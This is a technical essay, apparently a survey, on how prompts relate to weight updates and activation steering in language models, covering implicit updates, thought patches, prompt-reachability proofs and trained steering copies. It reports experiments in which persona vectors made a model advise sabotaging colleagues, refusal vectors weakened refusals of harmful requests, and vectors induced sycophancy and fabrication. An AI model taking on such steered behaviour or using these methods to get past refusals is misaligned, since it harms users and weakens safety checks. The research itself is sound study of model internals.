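The update has only one nonzero entry. Adding it to W gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which maps (1, 0) to (1, 1). With this new matrix, the model produces exactly the same result without the prompt as it did with the prompt and the original W.

Suppose the model keeps the changed matrix and receives another query, for which attention's output is (0, 1). The matrix leaves (0, 1) unchanged, just as the original did, so the update has no effect on this query. The actual prompt might well have changed attention's output here too, perhaps to (1, 1). Reproducing that change takes a different update, with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). A prompt therefore corresponds to a collection of weight changes, one for every token the model processes.

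Fine-tuning changes the weights once and applies that change to every query. A gradient step on one example in a simple layer has the same form as the implicit update. Both are a column times a row, and neither affects inputs at right angles to that row. But in fine-tuning the row comes from the training example, while in the implicit update it comes from the query. So someone can fine-tune a model before knowing the query, but can't compute the implicit update until the model has read the query together with the prompt, because the formula contains A(C, x).

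### The part that resembles a steering vector

The formula for ΔW leaves out the residual stream. In a real transformer, attention's output goes into the feedforward network but also continues past it in the stream. Changing W corrects what the network adds to the stream, but the stream still lacks δA. In the example, the network would behave as if it had received (1, 1), but the stream would still hold (1, 0).

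Dherin and colleagues fix this with a second update, which adds δA to the network's final bias, a list of trained numbers that the network adds to its output whatever the input. Activation steering also adds a list of numbers to the residual stream, and they compare this part of the update to steering vectors, including the task vectors of Hendel and colleagues and the function vectors of Todd and colleagues. They compare the change to W to a known technique for editing facts in a model, which also uses rank-one matrices. They suggest that steering and fact editing both intervene on the mechanism by which a model adapts to its context.

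The vector in the theorem resembles a steering vector, but it differs for each token and layer, whereas a steering vector is usually the same wherever the experimenter adds it. Heyman and Vandeputte's way of writing a prompt as additions to activations also works here, without changing any weights. Adding δA right after attention makes the rest of the layer run exactly as it would with the prompt. If the theorem shows that prompts are equivalent to fine-tuning, then this shows equally well that prompts are equivalent to steering with a vector tailored to every token, though not that a single vector could replace a prompt.

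### From regression to Gemma

Dherin and colleagues checked their equations on a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression. The outputs of the model with the prompt and the model with changed weights differed by around a millionth. This shows that rounding errors don't build up and spoil the match, but it isn't evidence about how models learn, because the equations guarantee a match in any model.

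Their comparison with real fine-tuning is more informative, because it could have failed. They gave a transformer more and more regression examples in its prompt and calculated the implicit weight updates. Separately, they fine-tuned the feedforward weights on the same examples. Test error fell similarly in both cases, and the two weight changes pointed in similar directions. However, the model was trained to do regression from examples, which is the setting most favorable to the idea.

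They also replaced attention with a recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one step at a time and is worse at learning from examples. The theorem covers both designs. The implicit updates changed less and less as examples accumulated with attention, but never stabilized with the recurrent network. Since models that learn badly from their input also have implicit updates, any explanation of why a model learns well has to come from how the updates behave, not from their existence.

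Two later papers extended the theorem toward models that people use. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) proved it for every token position and for later layers, with a more realistic arrangement of the residual stream and normalization (the rescaling of activations between steps). The paper tested it only on regression.

Models such as Llama and Gemma have no final bias to absorb the vector part. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026) show in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* that a rank-one change to the network's last weight matrix can absorb it in Llama-style layers. In Gemma-style layers, a change to a list of trained scaling factors absorbs it.

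Researchers tested this on a Gemma model with one billion parameters. They asked it for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot, then removed the request and calculated new weights for each word of the answer. With high-precision arithmetic, the model produced the same tokens as before. At the lower precision common in practice, 87.5% of the tokens matched, and a more stable version of the calculation made them all match. The method also worked when the prompt included an image.

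However, their algorithm must first run the original model on the full prompt and record the activations at every layer to find the new weights, so it doesn't save the computation needed to process the prompt. Goldwaser and colleagues also note that infinitely many weight changes would give the same output. They prefer small, rank-one changes spread over the layers, partly because these are easier to interpret. It is therefore a little misleading to speak of "the" weight change that a prompt produces, since researchers choose one from many equivalent changes.

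### Thought patches

A weight change that lasts for one token differs from ordinary fine-tuning, so Dherin and colleagues looked for a single change that could replace a prompt for many queries. They calculated the exact update for each query in a sample, then found the matrix that reproduced the effects of all these updates with the smallest total squared error, which they call a thought patch. In a one-layer regression model, patches built from a few queries worked badly on new ones, but they worked better as the sample grew toward 100 queries.

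The two-dimensional example shows why a patch is generally inexact. Adding both updates to W gives a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), which correctly turns (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 1). It turns a third query, (1, 1), into (2, 2). If the real prompt would have turned that query into (1, 2), no matrix can get all three right, because a matrix's effect on the first two queries determines its effect on the third.

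Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, developed the idea for Gemma. Their patch has a matrix part and a vector part. The vector is a difference in means: the average of attention's output with the instruction minus its output without it. Of all single vectors, this average has the smallest total squared distance from the exact vectors for individual tokens, and they offer this as a justification for the usual way of computing steering vectors. This justifies averaging if one vector has to represent a prompt's effect on many tokens. But the vector closest to the prompt's activations is not necessarily the best at producing the behavior, and Ye and colleagues found that success depended heavily on which tokens went into the average.

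These are the accuracies of the one-billion-parameter Gemma model with the instruction in its prompt, and with a patch in place of the instruction:

| Task | Instruction | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying a few numbers | 100% | 100% |
| French to English | 97% | 93% |
| Spanish to English | 98% | 95% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79% | 48% |
| Recalling 32 invented pairs | 100% | 91% |

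The patch also did well at rewriting toxic comments. About 91% of the originals were toxic, compared with 6% of the patched model's versions and 7% of those written with the instruction. However, the patched model's versions were less similar to the reference rewrites. For the invented pairs, accuracy fell sharply when the question was worded differently from those used to build the patch. Mazzawi and colleagues treat this as overfitting, a familiar problem in ordinary training. Their procedure also resembles training in that it runs through batches of examples and changes the weights gradually.

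So a prompt is exactly equivalent to a change of weights only when that change applies to a single token. A lasting change, such as fine-tuning, only approximates the prompt's effect, sometimes poorly.

### Whether real models learn by gradient descent

Dherin and colleagues then describe reading a prompt as a learning process. If the prompt's tokens arrive one at a time, each token changes the implicit update, producing a sequence of weight matrices. They show that every step in this sequence has the form of a gradient descent step.

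As they acknowledge, this form follows from simple algebra. Gradient descent lowers a measure of error called a loss. If the loss can change at every step, any sequence of weights counts as gradient descent. Suppose a weight goes from 0 to 3 and then back to 1. With a step size of 1, the first move is a gradient step on the loss −3w, and the second is a gradient step on the loss 2w. Both descriptions are correct, but no learning took place, because we chose each loss to fit the move.

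The description also holds for any prompt and for an untrained model with random weights. Dherin and colleagues therefore emphasize the size of each step, which reflects how much the new token changes attention's output. They also show that the process becomes a true gradient step on a regression problem when attention is simplified and the weights are set by hand, much as von Oswald and colleagues had found.

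Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that the early papers showed only that some transformers can carry out gradient descent, not that ordinary language models do. Those papers mostly relied on hand-written weights or on models trained specifically to learn from lists of examples. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the hand-written query and key matrices of von Oswald and colleagues would be more than 99.99% zeros, and LLaMA-7B's actual matrices are far less sparse.

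Shen and colleagues also point to the order of the examples. Order does not affect standard gradient descent, which averages the error over all the examples, but it often changes how a language model responds to a prompt. The researchers gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of sorting news by topic, in ten different orders. The model's output varied more across these orders than it did after fine-tuning on the same examples, even with variants of gradient descent whose results can depend on order.

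They then compared the ten most probable next tokens after prompting and after fine-tuning. These lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in a different order. However, most pairs of models fine-tuned with different training settings also had little overlap, so this test would probably have found a difference whatever the mechanism. The accuracy figures are better evidence. Fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight news examples and needed 512 to reach 69%, roughly what prompting achieved with far fewer. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence remains a hypothesis. They tested only a few of the many subsets of weights in which a model might be carrying out gradient descent.

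Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, reexamined the evidence of Dai and colleagues, including their finding that prompting and fine-tuning change attention's output in similar directions. They repeated the comparison on models with random weights, which can't learn from examples, and found similarities at least as high overall as in trained models. On one sentiment task, the score was 0.09 for the untrained model and 0.05 for the trained one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. On a second measure, which compares changes in attention scores, the trained model scored higher on some tasks.

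Deutch and colleagues also point out that when a model reads a prompt, what happens at a layer depends only on the layers below it. When someone fine-tunes the whole model, the change at each layer also depends on the layers above, because the error signal comes from the output. They tried a form of gradient descent that trains each layer on its own guess at the next token. The average similarity in attention's output rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. They take this as a hint that some weaker version of the claim may be true.

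*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) develops a version of the gradient-descent account for classification that keeps the softmax, and *Context Collapse* (2026), an overview, still lists the account among the main theories of in-context learning. The theorem of Dherin and colleagues avoids the objections about simplified attention and hand-written weights, but only because it makes a weaker claim, which doesn't require the model to be following gradient descent. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) tries to prepare models so that a gradient step on a text has the same effect as putting the text in the prompt, which would be unnecessary if ordinary fine-tuning already did what prompting does.

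### Arguments and gibberish

Suppose a model is about to recommend a drug, and the prompt mentions that the patient is allergic to it. Some change to the model's weights would produce the same next word without that warning in the prompt. The same is true of a prompt made of random characters, or one that flatters the model. Because this equivalence holds for all of these prompts, it can't show whether the warning works as a reason or merely as a cause.

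The theorem doesn't address this because it takes attention's output with the prompt, A(C, x), as given. If the model does anything like weighing the allergy against the drug's benefits, part of that work goes into producing A(C, x) at each layer, and the update reflects only the result. Suppose a string of random characters happened to have exactly the same effect on attention's output as the warning. The two updates would be identical. But if a doctor added that the allergy test had been a false alarm, a model that understood the warning would go back to recommending the drug, and there is no reason to expect the same with the random characters in the warning's place. This difference shows up only when one compares the updates for many related prompts.

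Even if retraining a model bypasses its reasons, and reading a prompt is in some sense retraining, it does not follow that prompts bypass its reasons too, because the two premises use "retraining" in different senses. People worry about retraining because someone changes a model's weights whether or not the model would see any reason for the change. The theorem is about a weight change that nobody makes, and that nobody could work out without first letting the model read the prompt.

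The theorem undermines one defense of prompting, that prompts respect a model's reasons because they leave its weights alone. The random characters also leave the weights alone, and if a change of weights could have exactly the same effect on the next word, then leaving the weights alone can't be enough to make an influence respectful.

A thought patch, by contrast, changes the model's weights and removes the instruction from the prompt. An instruction in a prompt stays where later tokens can attend to it, and a user can refer to it, question it or cancel it. Once a patch has replaced the instruction, the model's input no longer contains anything to cancel. The exact updates can't be used to test whether this matters, because they are recalculated at every token and would include the effect of the cancellation. Mazzawi and colleagues measured how well patched models perform their tasks. An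 obvious next experiment is to tell a patched model to stop and see whether it complies as readily as a model with the instruction in its prompt.

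## The view that steering produces states no prompt can produce

Mishra and colleagues prove that steered activations are almost surely not prompt-reachable, meaning that no text input would produce them in the unaltered model. They start with a steered model and ask whether any prompt could have put it in the same state, whereas people who claim that a prompt works like a change in belief or weights start with a prompt and look for something equivalent to it. If prompt-reachability is the right test of sameness, prompting and steering differ in kind.

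### Prompts as points in a continuous space

A model has a fixed vocabulary and a limit on input length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, though enormous. Even without the limit, the prompts would be countable, meaning that one could list them all in order, starting with the one-token prompts, then the two-token prompts, and so on. An activation, however, is a vector whose numbers can in theory take any value, and no list, even an infinite one, includes every point in a continuous space. Prompts therefore produce only scattered points in the space of activations. Mishra and colleagues call the rest of the space "holes" and describe the map from prompts to activations as non-surjective, meaning that it misses some points.

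Suppose an experimenter steers a single token whose ordinary activation is h, using a random vector v. The result is prompt-reachable only if h + v is one of the scattered points, so v must equal the difference between one of those points and h. Only countably many vectors qualify, so the probability of drawing one is zero. Similarly, a random number between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a fraction such as 3/7, although there are infinitely many fractions.

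Real steering vectors aren't random, though. Researchers usually compute them from the model's own activations, so steering with them might systematically produce activations that a prompt can also produce. This can happen when the vector comes from a single pair of prompts. For example, adding the "Love" minus "Hate" vector from Activation Addition to the activation at the last token of "Hate", with a coefficient of 1, gives exactly the activation for "Love". A proof about real steering has to show that this is a special case.

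### Different prompts give different activations

The proof builds on an earlier result. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, showed that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. They take any two prompts and consider the squared distance between the activations, as a function of the model's weights Θ:

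D(Θ) = ‖activation for prompt 1 − activation for prompt 2‖².

If the model uses smooth activation functions, as most current designs do, D is real-analytic, which means that a power series gives its exact value near any point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve on a page has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing a single choice of weights that gives the two prompts different activations, for instance by making an attention head attend to the first token where the prompts differ. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same activation, and the researchers also prove that gradient descent doesn't move the weights onto the measure-zero set.

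They then searched for two prompts that give the same last-token activation. Among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, they found none in any model they tested. The smallest distance between two activations in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. They also took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added each token in the vocabulary to them in turn, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without finding a match. Someone can still create a match deliberately, for example by giving two words the same embedding.

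Since activations identify prompts, it should be possible to recover a prompt from its activations. The researchers' algorithm, SIPIT, takes the activations at every position of one layer. It tries tokens in the first position until one produces the matching activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. With GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

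### Random, computed and purpose-built vectors

Mishra and colleagues extend the argument to a model with a vector added at every token. Let S(i) be the steered activation at token i of one prompt, and P(k) the ordinary activation at token k of another. For random weights and a random steering vector, they prove that

Pr[S(i) = P(k)] = 0.

They replace D with a function that also depends on the vector:

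g(Θ, v) = ‖P(k) − (N(i) + v)‖².

Here N(i) is the steered model's activation at token i just before the experimenter adds v there. When v is zero, g is the ordinary distance between two prompts' activations, which Nikolaou and colleagues had shown is nonzero for some weights. So g isn't zero everywhere, and the steered and ordinary activations coincide only for a set of weights and vectors with measure zero.

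A difference in means depends on the weights, because the weights determine the activations being averaged. It is still a finite sum of real-analytic functions, so the same method works if at least one choice of weights makes the steered and ordinary activations differ. Mishra and colleagues construct such weights under three conditions: each set of contrasting prompts contains at least two prompts, which excludes the "Love" and "Hate" case; the prompts vary in length; and no position has the same token in every prompt in a set.

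They say that all practical sets meet these conditions, but the condition about tokens, taken literally, fails for most chat models, because their prompts start with the same formatting tokens and usually end with the same ones. The flaw seems to be more in the wording than in the result, since identical endings in the two sets cancel in the part of the proof that relies on last tokens.

An experimenter could also choose the vector to force a match, by setting it to P(k) − N(i). S(i) then equals P(k) by construction, but Mishra and colleagues prove that the match almost surely fails at the next token:

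Pr[S(i+1) = P(k+1)] = 0.

To match a prompt over a whole answer, the same steering vector would have to produce the target activations at every token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the steered model computes (2, 2) before the vector is added and the target is (3.5, 1.5), so the vector is (1.5, −0.5). At the next token the model computes (1, 0) and the target is (3, 1). The vector needed is now (2, 1), but the experimenter adds (1.5, −0.5) again and gets (2.5, −0.5).

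The theorem wouldn't apply if an experimenter changed the vector at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte's subtraction gives the additions that would reproduce a prompt's effect on an answer, and *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives conditions under which steering can match a prompt's effect on an attention head's output. So sufficiently tailored steering can reproduce a prompt's effect on the activations, but ordinary steering almost never has exactly the effect that a prompt could have had.

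### Searching for the missing prompt

Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used small models, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, because the search has to try many tokens. One set of tests added vectors for an "evil" persona at the middle layer. The coefficient was 2 for Qwen and 1 for Llama and Gemma, whose answers were unusable at 2. When asked how to get ahead quickly in a career, the unsteered Llama model recommended clear goals and a strong network. The steered model said not to waste time on mediocre people and not to hesitate to sabotage anyone in the way.

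The researchers ran SIPIT on the activations for ten such questions and for ten requests that the models normally refuse, where the vector made refusal less likely. SIPIT recovered the prompts from the ordinary activations. It failed at the first token on the steered activations, for every prompt and every model, because no token's activation was close. When the researchers made it accept the nearest token at each position, it usually returned the original question exactly, and the unaltered model gave its usual harmless answer to that question.

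The original prompt stayed the nearest even at high coefficients, which could happen even if steering moved the activations a long way. Suppose two tokens have activations (0, 0) and (1, 0), and steering moves the first to (0, 10). It is now 10 units from where it started and about 10.05 from the other token, so the original is still the closest match, although the move was ten times the gap between the two tokens. If steering mostly pushes activations at right angles to the differences between tokens, the nearest prompt is a poor measure of how far they have moved.

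The failure at the first token is weaker evidence than it sounds. The activation there can't depend on later text, so an unaltered model can produce only one activation there for each token in its vocabulary. Because the researchers added the vector at the first token too, almost any vector of noticeable length would have produced an activation that matched none of these. SIPIT also assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original.

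To relax that assumption, they put up to 64 worked examples before the question, using only the refusal vector for comparison. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model began to behave more like the steered one, but its activations were closest to the steered activations with no examples and moved further away as examples were added. In the other two models, the distance also rose, but only slightly. This is decent evidence that the examples and the vector produced similar behaviour by different means. But total distance counts every difference between two activations, and adding 64 examples also changes the topics, format and length of the input. The activations could have moved toward the steered state in the direction that mattered for the behaviour while moving away in many others.

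In another test, the researchers told the Llama model to copy out an answer that steering had produced. It did so word for word, but its activations still didn't match those of the steered model. The mismatch supports the theorem, but the identical wording conflicts with a caption in their paper that reads "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt." Their proof is about activations, and a prompt can produce the same words through different activations.

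### The dispute over belief

Mishra and colleagues disagree with the belief theory of Bigelow and colleagues. They call it a useful abstraction but see "a fundamental disconnect at the level of internal behavior," because there may be no set of examples that reproduces the steered activations. They compare the theory to the claim that in-context learning is gradient descent, which Mishra and Khashabi criticized in earlier work with Shen.

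The belief theory's equation predicts the odds of one answer over another, and many activations give the same odds. The theorems would refute the theory only if it required identical activations, which it doesn't. In the invented two-word vocabulary of "lovely" and "dreadful", steering produced scores of 3.5 and 1.5, which give "lovely" an 88% chance. A prompt that produced scores of 4.5 and 2.5 would give the same 88%, because softmax depends only on the difference between scores. The prompt would match the steered model's belief even though the activations differed. Mishra and colleagues do rule out the stronger reading, on which a steering vector is a prompt in another format and some text must correspond to it.

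### A nudge or a distortion

The probability of an exact match is zero however short the vector is. If the experimenter divided the persona vector by a billion, the steered activations would still almost surely be unreachable, but the model would give its usual advice about careers. The theorems therefore apply equally to a slight nudge and a gross distortion. They also don't show that steered activations are far from reachable ones. A random real number is almost never a fraction, but there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate closeness to future work.

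They also leave out rounding. Computers often store each number in an activation with 16 bits, so an activation of 2,048 numbers has about 10^9,864 possible values. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^10,000 different prompts of 2,000 tokens. That is more prompts than activations, so some prompts must share an activation, and we can't show by counting alone that no prompt produces a particular steered activation. But nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, and there are only 10^100 prompts of 20 tokens, far fewer than the possible activations. When the researchers repeated their tests on a Llama model with weights rounded to four bits, they still found no match.

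How far steering takes a model from its usual states is an empirical question. The function vectors that Shih and colleagues tested had to be dozens of times longer than the natural difference between prompts before they worked well. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, report that steering vectors often need to be at least about as long as the activation itself, and that strong steering makes the text less fluent. To correct this, they trained a second network on a billion ordinary activations. They add random noise to a steered activation and the network removes it, which moves the activation back toward the usual range. With persona vectors for three traits, this gave more fluent answers at the same strength of persona. Some of the distortion was evidently unnecessary for producing the persona, though almost surely no prompt could produce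 the corrected activations either.

Part of the problem may be that a steering vector moves activations in a straight line. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) studies questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Ordinary activations for these questions lie near a curved surface, or manifold. Adding a vector moves them off this surface, whereas steering along it gives outputs more like the model's natural ones. *Why Steering Works* (2026) similarly assumes, in its model of steering, that later layers process an activation less reliably the further it is from the manifold. On both accounts the departure is a matter of degree, but the theorems address only whether it occurs.

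Even a large departure from the natural distribution of activations may not matter. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common ways of editing activations, including differences in means, cause such departures. They call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. For example, if W is the next weight matrix and Wv = 0, then adding v to an activation h doesn't change the result of that step, because W(h + v) = Wh. They call a departure pernicious if it activates pathways that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs, so that the expected answer comes from the wrong mechanism. Whether a departure counts as harmless or pernicious depends on what the experimenter wants to conclude.

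In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether an edit's distance from natural activations reveals the pernicious cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways did nothing on ordinary test prompts, and switching them off showed which edits had relied on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", edits that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than edits that succeeded through the model's own mechanism. In unmodified models, at most 0.2% of successful mean-difference edits depended on later activity outside its normal range. That is reassuring about steering, but the check caught almost none of the planted pathways in which each unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

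### Whether text is the right boundary

Mishra and colleagues compare steering to a brain-computer interface. The comparison captures the privileged access that steering requires, but it less clearly bears on whether a prompt could produce the same state. A stimulator that exactly copied the nerve signals of a voluntary movement would put the muscle in a state the person could have produced, even though the person hadn't decided to move. The stimulator also acts after any decision, while a vector added at the middle layer acts before the model has selected a word.

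Some activations are out of reach of prompts because text is discrete. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved that standard transformers are almost always surjective, meaning that any output can be produced by some input, if the input vectors can be chosen freely instead of taken from the table of word embeddings. They demonstrated this by finding input vectors that made GPT-2 produce a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published years after its training. They note that the theorem doesn't carry over to ordinary prompts. Mishra and colleagues likewise exclude soft prompts, which are trained vectors used in place of word vectors in the input, from their claim. In principle, then, input vectors that don't correspond to words could produce the steered activations that text prompts cannot.

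Whether a prompt could produce the same state is therefore a poor test of whether an influence engages reasons. Some models accept pictures, which enter as vectors that needn't match any word. A photograph of a patient's allergy card would almost certainly put such a model in a state that no text could reproduce exactly. Yet it would give the model the same reason as a typed warning, and a doctor could still rebut it by pointing out that the card belongs to someone else. Similarly, people with cochlear implants hear through electrical pulses unlike any signal a healthy ear sends to the brain, and they can still weigh the arguments they hear.

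A better argument that unreachability matters is based on training. If a language model can weigh considerations at all, it learned to do so on activations that text produces, and the ability may fail on very different ones. The garbage that two of the models produced at a coefficient of 2 is consistent with such a failure. But whether the ability fails depends on what the later layers do with the activation, and an unreachable activation can still work well. In the experiment by Shih and colleagues, the altered positions contradicted the written text, a mismatch that ordinary text would not be expected to produce, yet the models usually reasoned from them correctly. In one version of the task, where the models wrote the steps themselves, they still followed the altered course about 86% of the time three steps later.

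We also can't conclude that someone offered the model a reason just because a prompt could have produced its state. Adding the "Love" minus "Hate" vector to the last token of "Hate" with a coefficient of 1 produces an activation that text can produce, while a coefficient of 1.01 almost surely doesn't. It would be strange if the experimenter engaged the model's reasons by using the first coefficient but bypassed them by using the second.

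## How closely one method can imitate the other

An ordinary steering vector almost never puts a model in exactly the state that a prompt would. But rewording a prompt also changes the activations, and few people would call two wordings of one instruction different kinds of influence. A fairer test is how closely steering can match a prompt's effects on activations and behavior. Most researchers who have studied this had a practical motive. Prompting usually controlled models better than steering did, and they wanted to know what their vectors lacked.

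### A prompt as a series of pushes

Heyman and Vandeputte treat prompting as a kind of steering that the model carries out itself. They write Δ for what the instruction adds to the activation at each token of the answer. Δ can depend on the instruction, the question and the answer so far. Ordinary steering replaces Δ with αv, which is the same at every token.

That replacement would be exact if Δ had the same direction and length at every token. Δ would then equal cv with the same c at every token, and the prompt would do just what a steering vector does.

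The first assumption is plausible if models store traits as directions. The second failed when Heyman and Vandeputte tested it on Llama-3.2-3B. They instructed the model to be sycophantic and measured the length of Δ at layer 16. It was close to zero at some tokens and largest at the boundaries between sentences and at points where the answer could turn either flattering or ordinary. This makes sense because a model that has just written "commercial" will probably continue with "ized" whether or not it is being sycophantic. The effect also varied across layers, and some layers added almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question.

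A constant vector has trouble imitating a prompt whose effect varies from token to token. Suppose a prompt pushes with strength 10 at one token in five and doesn't push at the others. A constant vector with the average strength, 2, is too weak where the push matters. Raising its strength to 10 fixes that but also disturbs the four tokens that the prompt would have left alone. This may be one reason strongly steered models lose coherence.

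### Copies trained on the prompt's effect

Heyman and Vandeputte then built replacement models, which try to reproduce Δ without the prompt. These keep the single direction but let the strength depend on the activation:

h + αλ(h)v.

Here λ(h) is a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. In the main version, training adjusts v and the weights in λ to bring the activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. The researchers applied these copies at one layer or at every layer. For comparison, they trained constant vectors the same way.

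They tested three traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up) on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Stronger steering tends to bring out more of the trait and make the text less coherent, so they compared trait scores at the level of coherence that prompted answers had:

| Method | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 29 | 30 | 35 |
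| Constant copy, one layer | 57 | 50 | 49 |
| Token-specific copy, one layer | 67 | 75 | 61 |
| Constant copy, every layer | 96 | 91 | 84 |
| Token-specific copy, every layer | 93 | 96 | 84 |
| Prompt | 92 | 96 | 72 |

The best copies match or beat the prompt. The table also suggests that varying the strength by token is only part of the explanation. Constant vectors improved a lot when trained to copy the prompt, and with steering at every layer, they did about as well as token-specific vectors.

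Their measurements of activations help explain this. They divided the distance between a method's push and the prompt's push by the length of the prompt's push, so a score of 0 means a perfect copy and 1 means no better than leaving the model alone. Steering at a single layer scored above 1 at that layer, so it left the activations further from the prompted ones than no steering would have. In later layers the score fell below 1, as those layers partly converted the uniform push into one that varied across tokens more like the prompt's.

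More surprisingly, from layer 10 onward, the best copy's activations were closer to the prompt's than those produced by a different instruction for the same trait. Anyone who counts two such instructions as the same influence would therefore have trouble using activations to argue that the copy is a different one.

However, this comparison favors the copy. The researchers trained it on five instructions for each trait, so it probably learned something like their average. If one instruction pushes a token by 4 and another by 6, a copy that pushes by 5 is 1 away from each, while the instructions are 2 apart. Still, the copy's errors were no bigger than differences that people normally ignore.

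For the persona tasks, the researchers also discarded prompted answers that were incoherent or didn't show the trait before training the copies. As they point out, this could let a copy surpass the prompt. A prompted model sometimes ignores an instruction or carries it out badly, and the copy wasn't trained on those cases. A copy that is more effective than the prompt is therefore, strictly speaking, less faithful to it.

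Copying worked less well for instructions about format, such as writing in a certain number of sections. The every-layer copies worked about as well as prompting in three models, but Gemma-2-9B followed 72% of the instructions with the copies and 86% with prompting. For several types of instruction, training hardly brought the activations closer to the prompted ones, which suggests that a single direction per layer can't represent what those instructions do. Training the copy to make the prompted answers probable usually worked better than training it to match the prompted activations.

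Some of these instructions contain a variable, such as the number in "include two sections," which a single vector for sections can't specify. When the researchers left such instructions out, the every-layer copy beat prompting in three of the four models. Heyman and Vandeputte also note in their ICML summary that the method handles single instructions, not full system prompts, so it can't yet replace prompting in general.

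### One shifted token in place of an added one

These copies are approximations learned from data. Zhu and Zhu worked out when an exact copy exists for a much smaller part of the computation, in which one attention head at one layer gathers information for one later token. Suppose a prompt token p comes after the last input token, t. They ask whether an experimenter could leave out p, add a vector r to the activation of t, and get the same output from the head.

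The head's output is the attention-weighted average of the tokens' values. The shifted t can replace both t and p without changing that output if its new weight is the sum of their old weights and its new value is the weighted average of their old values.

In an invented example with values of one number each, the earlier tokens have a total weight of 4 and a value of 0, t has a weight of 1 and a value of 2, and p has a weight of 3 and a value of 6. With the prompt, the output is

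(4 × 0 + 1 × 2 + 3 × 6) / (4 + 1 + 3) = 20/8 = 2.5.

Without p, the shifted t needs a weight of 1 + 3 = 4 and a value of (2 + 18)/4 = 5. The output is then (4 × 0 + 4 × 5)/8, which is again 2.5.

The difficulty is that a single vector r changes both the key and the value of t. Zhu and Zhu therefore assume that some direction z leaves the value alone but changes how well the key matches the query. This is a mild assumption, since heads compress activations into much shorter values and so ignore many directions. The vector is then

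r = s(h_p − h_t) + cz,

where h_p and h_t are the activations of the two tokens and s is p's share of their combined weight, or 3/4 in the example. The first part produces the right value. The experimenter then chooses c to correct the weight, which the z direction can do without disturbing the value.

But this r is calculated for one query, and the next token will usually have a different query. Suppose that query matches t better than p, so that t has a weight of 3 and p a weight of 1, while the earlier tokens still have a total weight of 4. The prompted output is now (3 × 2 + 1 × 6)/8 = 1.5. The shifted t still has a value of 5, and if the shift again multiplies its weight by four, the output is 60/16 = 3.75. With the prompt in place, a later query can match p strongly and t weakly, or the reverse, which is no longer possible once the two tokens are merged.

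The match still holds exactly for a new query if its difference from the old query is perpendicular to both the difference between the keys of p and t and the change that r makes to t's key. For other queries, Zhu and Zhu prove that the error is at most a constant times the query's distance from the set of queries that match exactly.

Longer prompts are harder to match because each additional token can add another direction along which the query must not change. There are up to two such directions with one prompt token and up to eleven with ten. Steering more tokens with the same vector makes matching harder in a similar way, so spreading the intervention across tokens doesn't necessarily make the match more robust.

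Zhu and Zhu tested these predictions on 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B, whose attention includes normalization and information about position that the proofs leave out. The error was very small within the matching set and grew with distance from it. It also tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens or steered tokens.

This result is local because the proof holds the rest of the context fixed. In a running model, a change at one layer alters the queries, keys and values at the next. A layer also has many heads, and the same vector must work for all of them. Zhu and Zhu construct an example with two heads in which each head has a suitable vector, but no single vector works for both. They suggest that one could look for a separate vector at every layer, but say they haven't shown whole models to be equivalent.

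It also doesn't conflict with the theorem that steered activations are almost surely unreachable by prompts. The match covers only the information a later token receives from one head, and the shifted token that supplies it can still be in a state that no text would produce.

The vector r also differs from the vectors people normally use. Zhu and Zhu compared difference-in-means vectors for safety with vectors built to match a safety prompt. They describe the two as highly correlated in the main text but report only "partial directional alignment" in the appendix, which seems the safer description.

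### Steering at the start and then stopping

A prompt affects an answer from a fixed place in the context, while most steering continues at every new token. Zhu and Zhu therefore tried Prefix Steering, which adds an ordinary difference-in-means vector only at the last token of the prompt, or only at the five positions starting there. They tested it on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were refusing harmful requests, sounding positive, being polite, and writing the final answer to a math problem in one of two formats.

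Steering at one or five positions often kept much of the control of continuous steering, and it reduced the models' accuracy less on unrelated questions or on the math. In one example, the researchers steered only the last token of a request for instructions to make a dangerous drug. The model began its reply with "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering.

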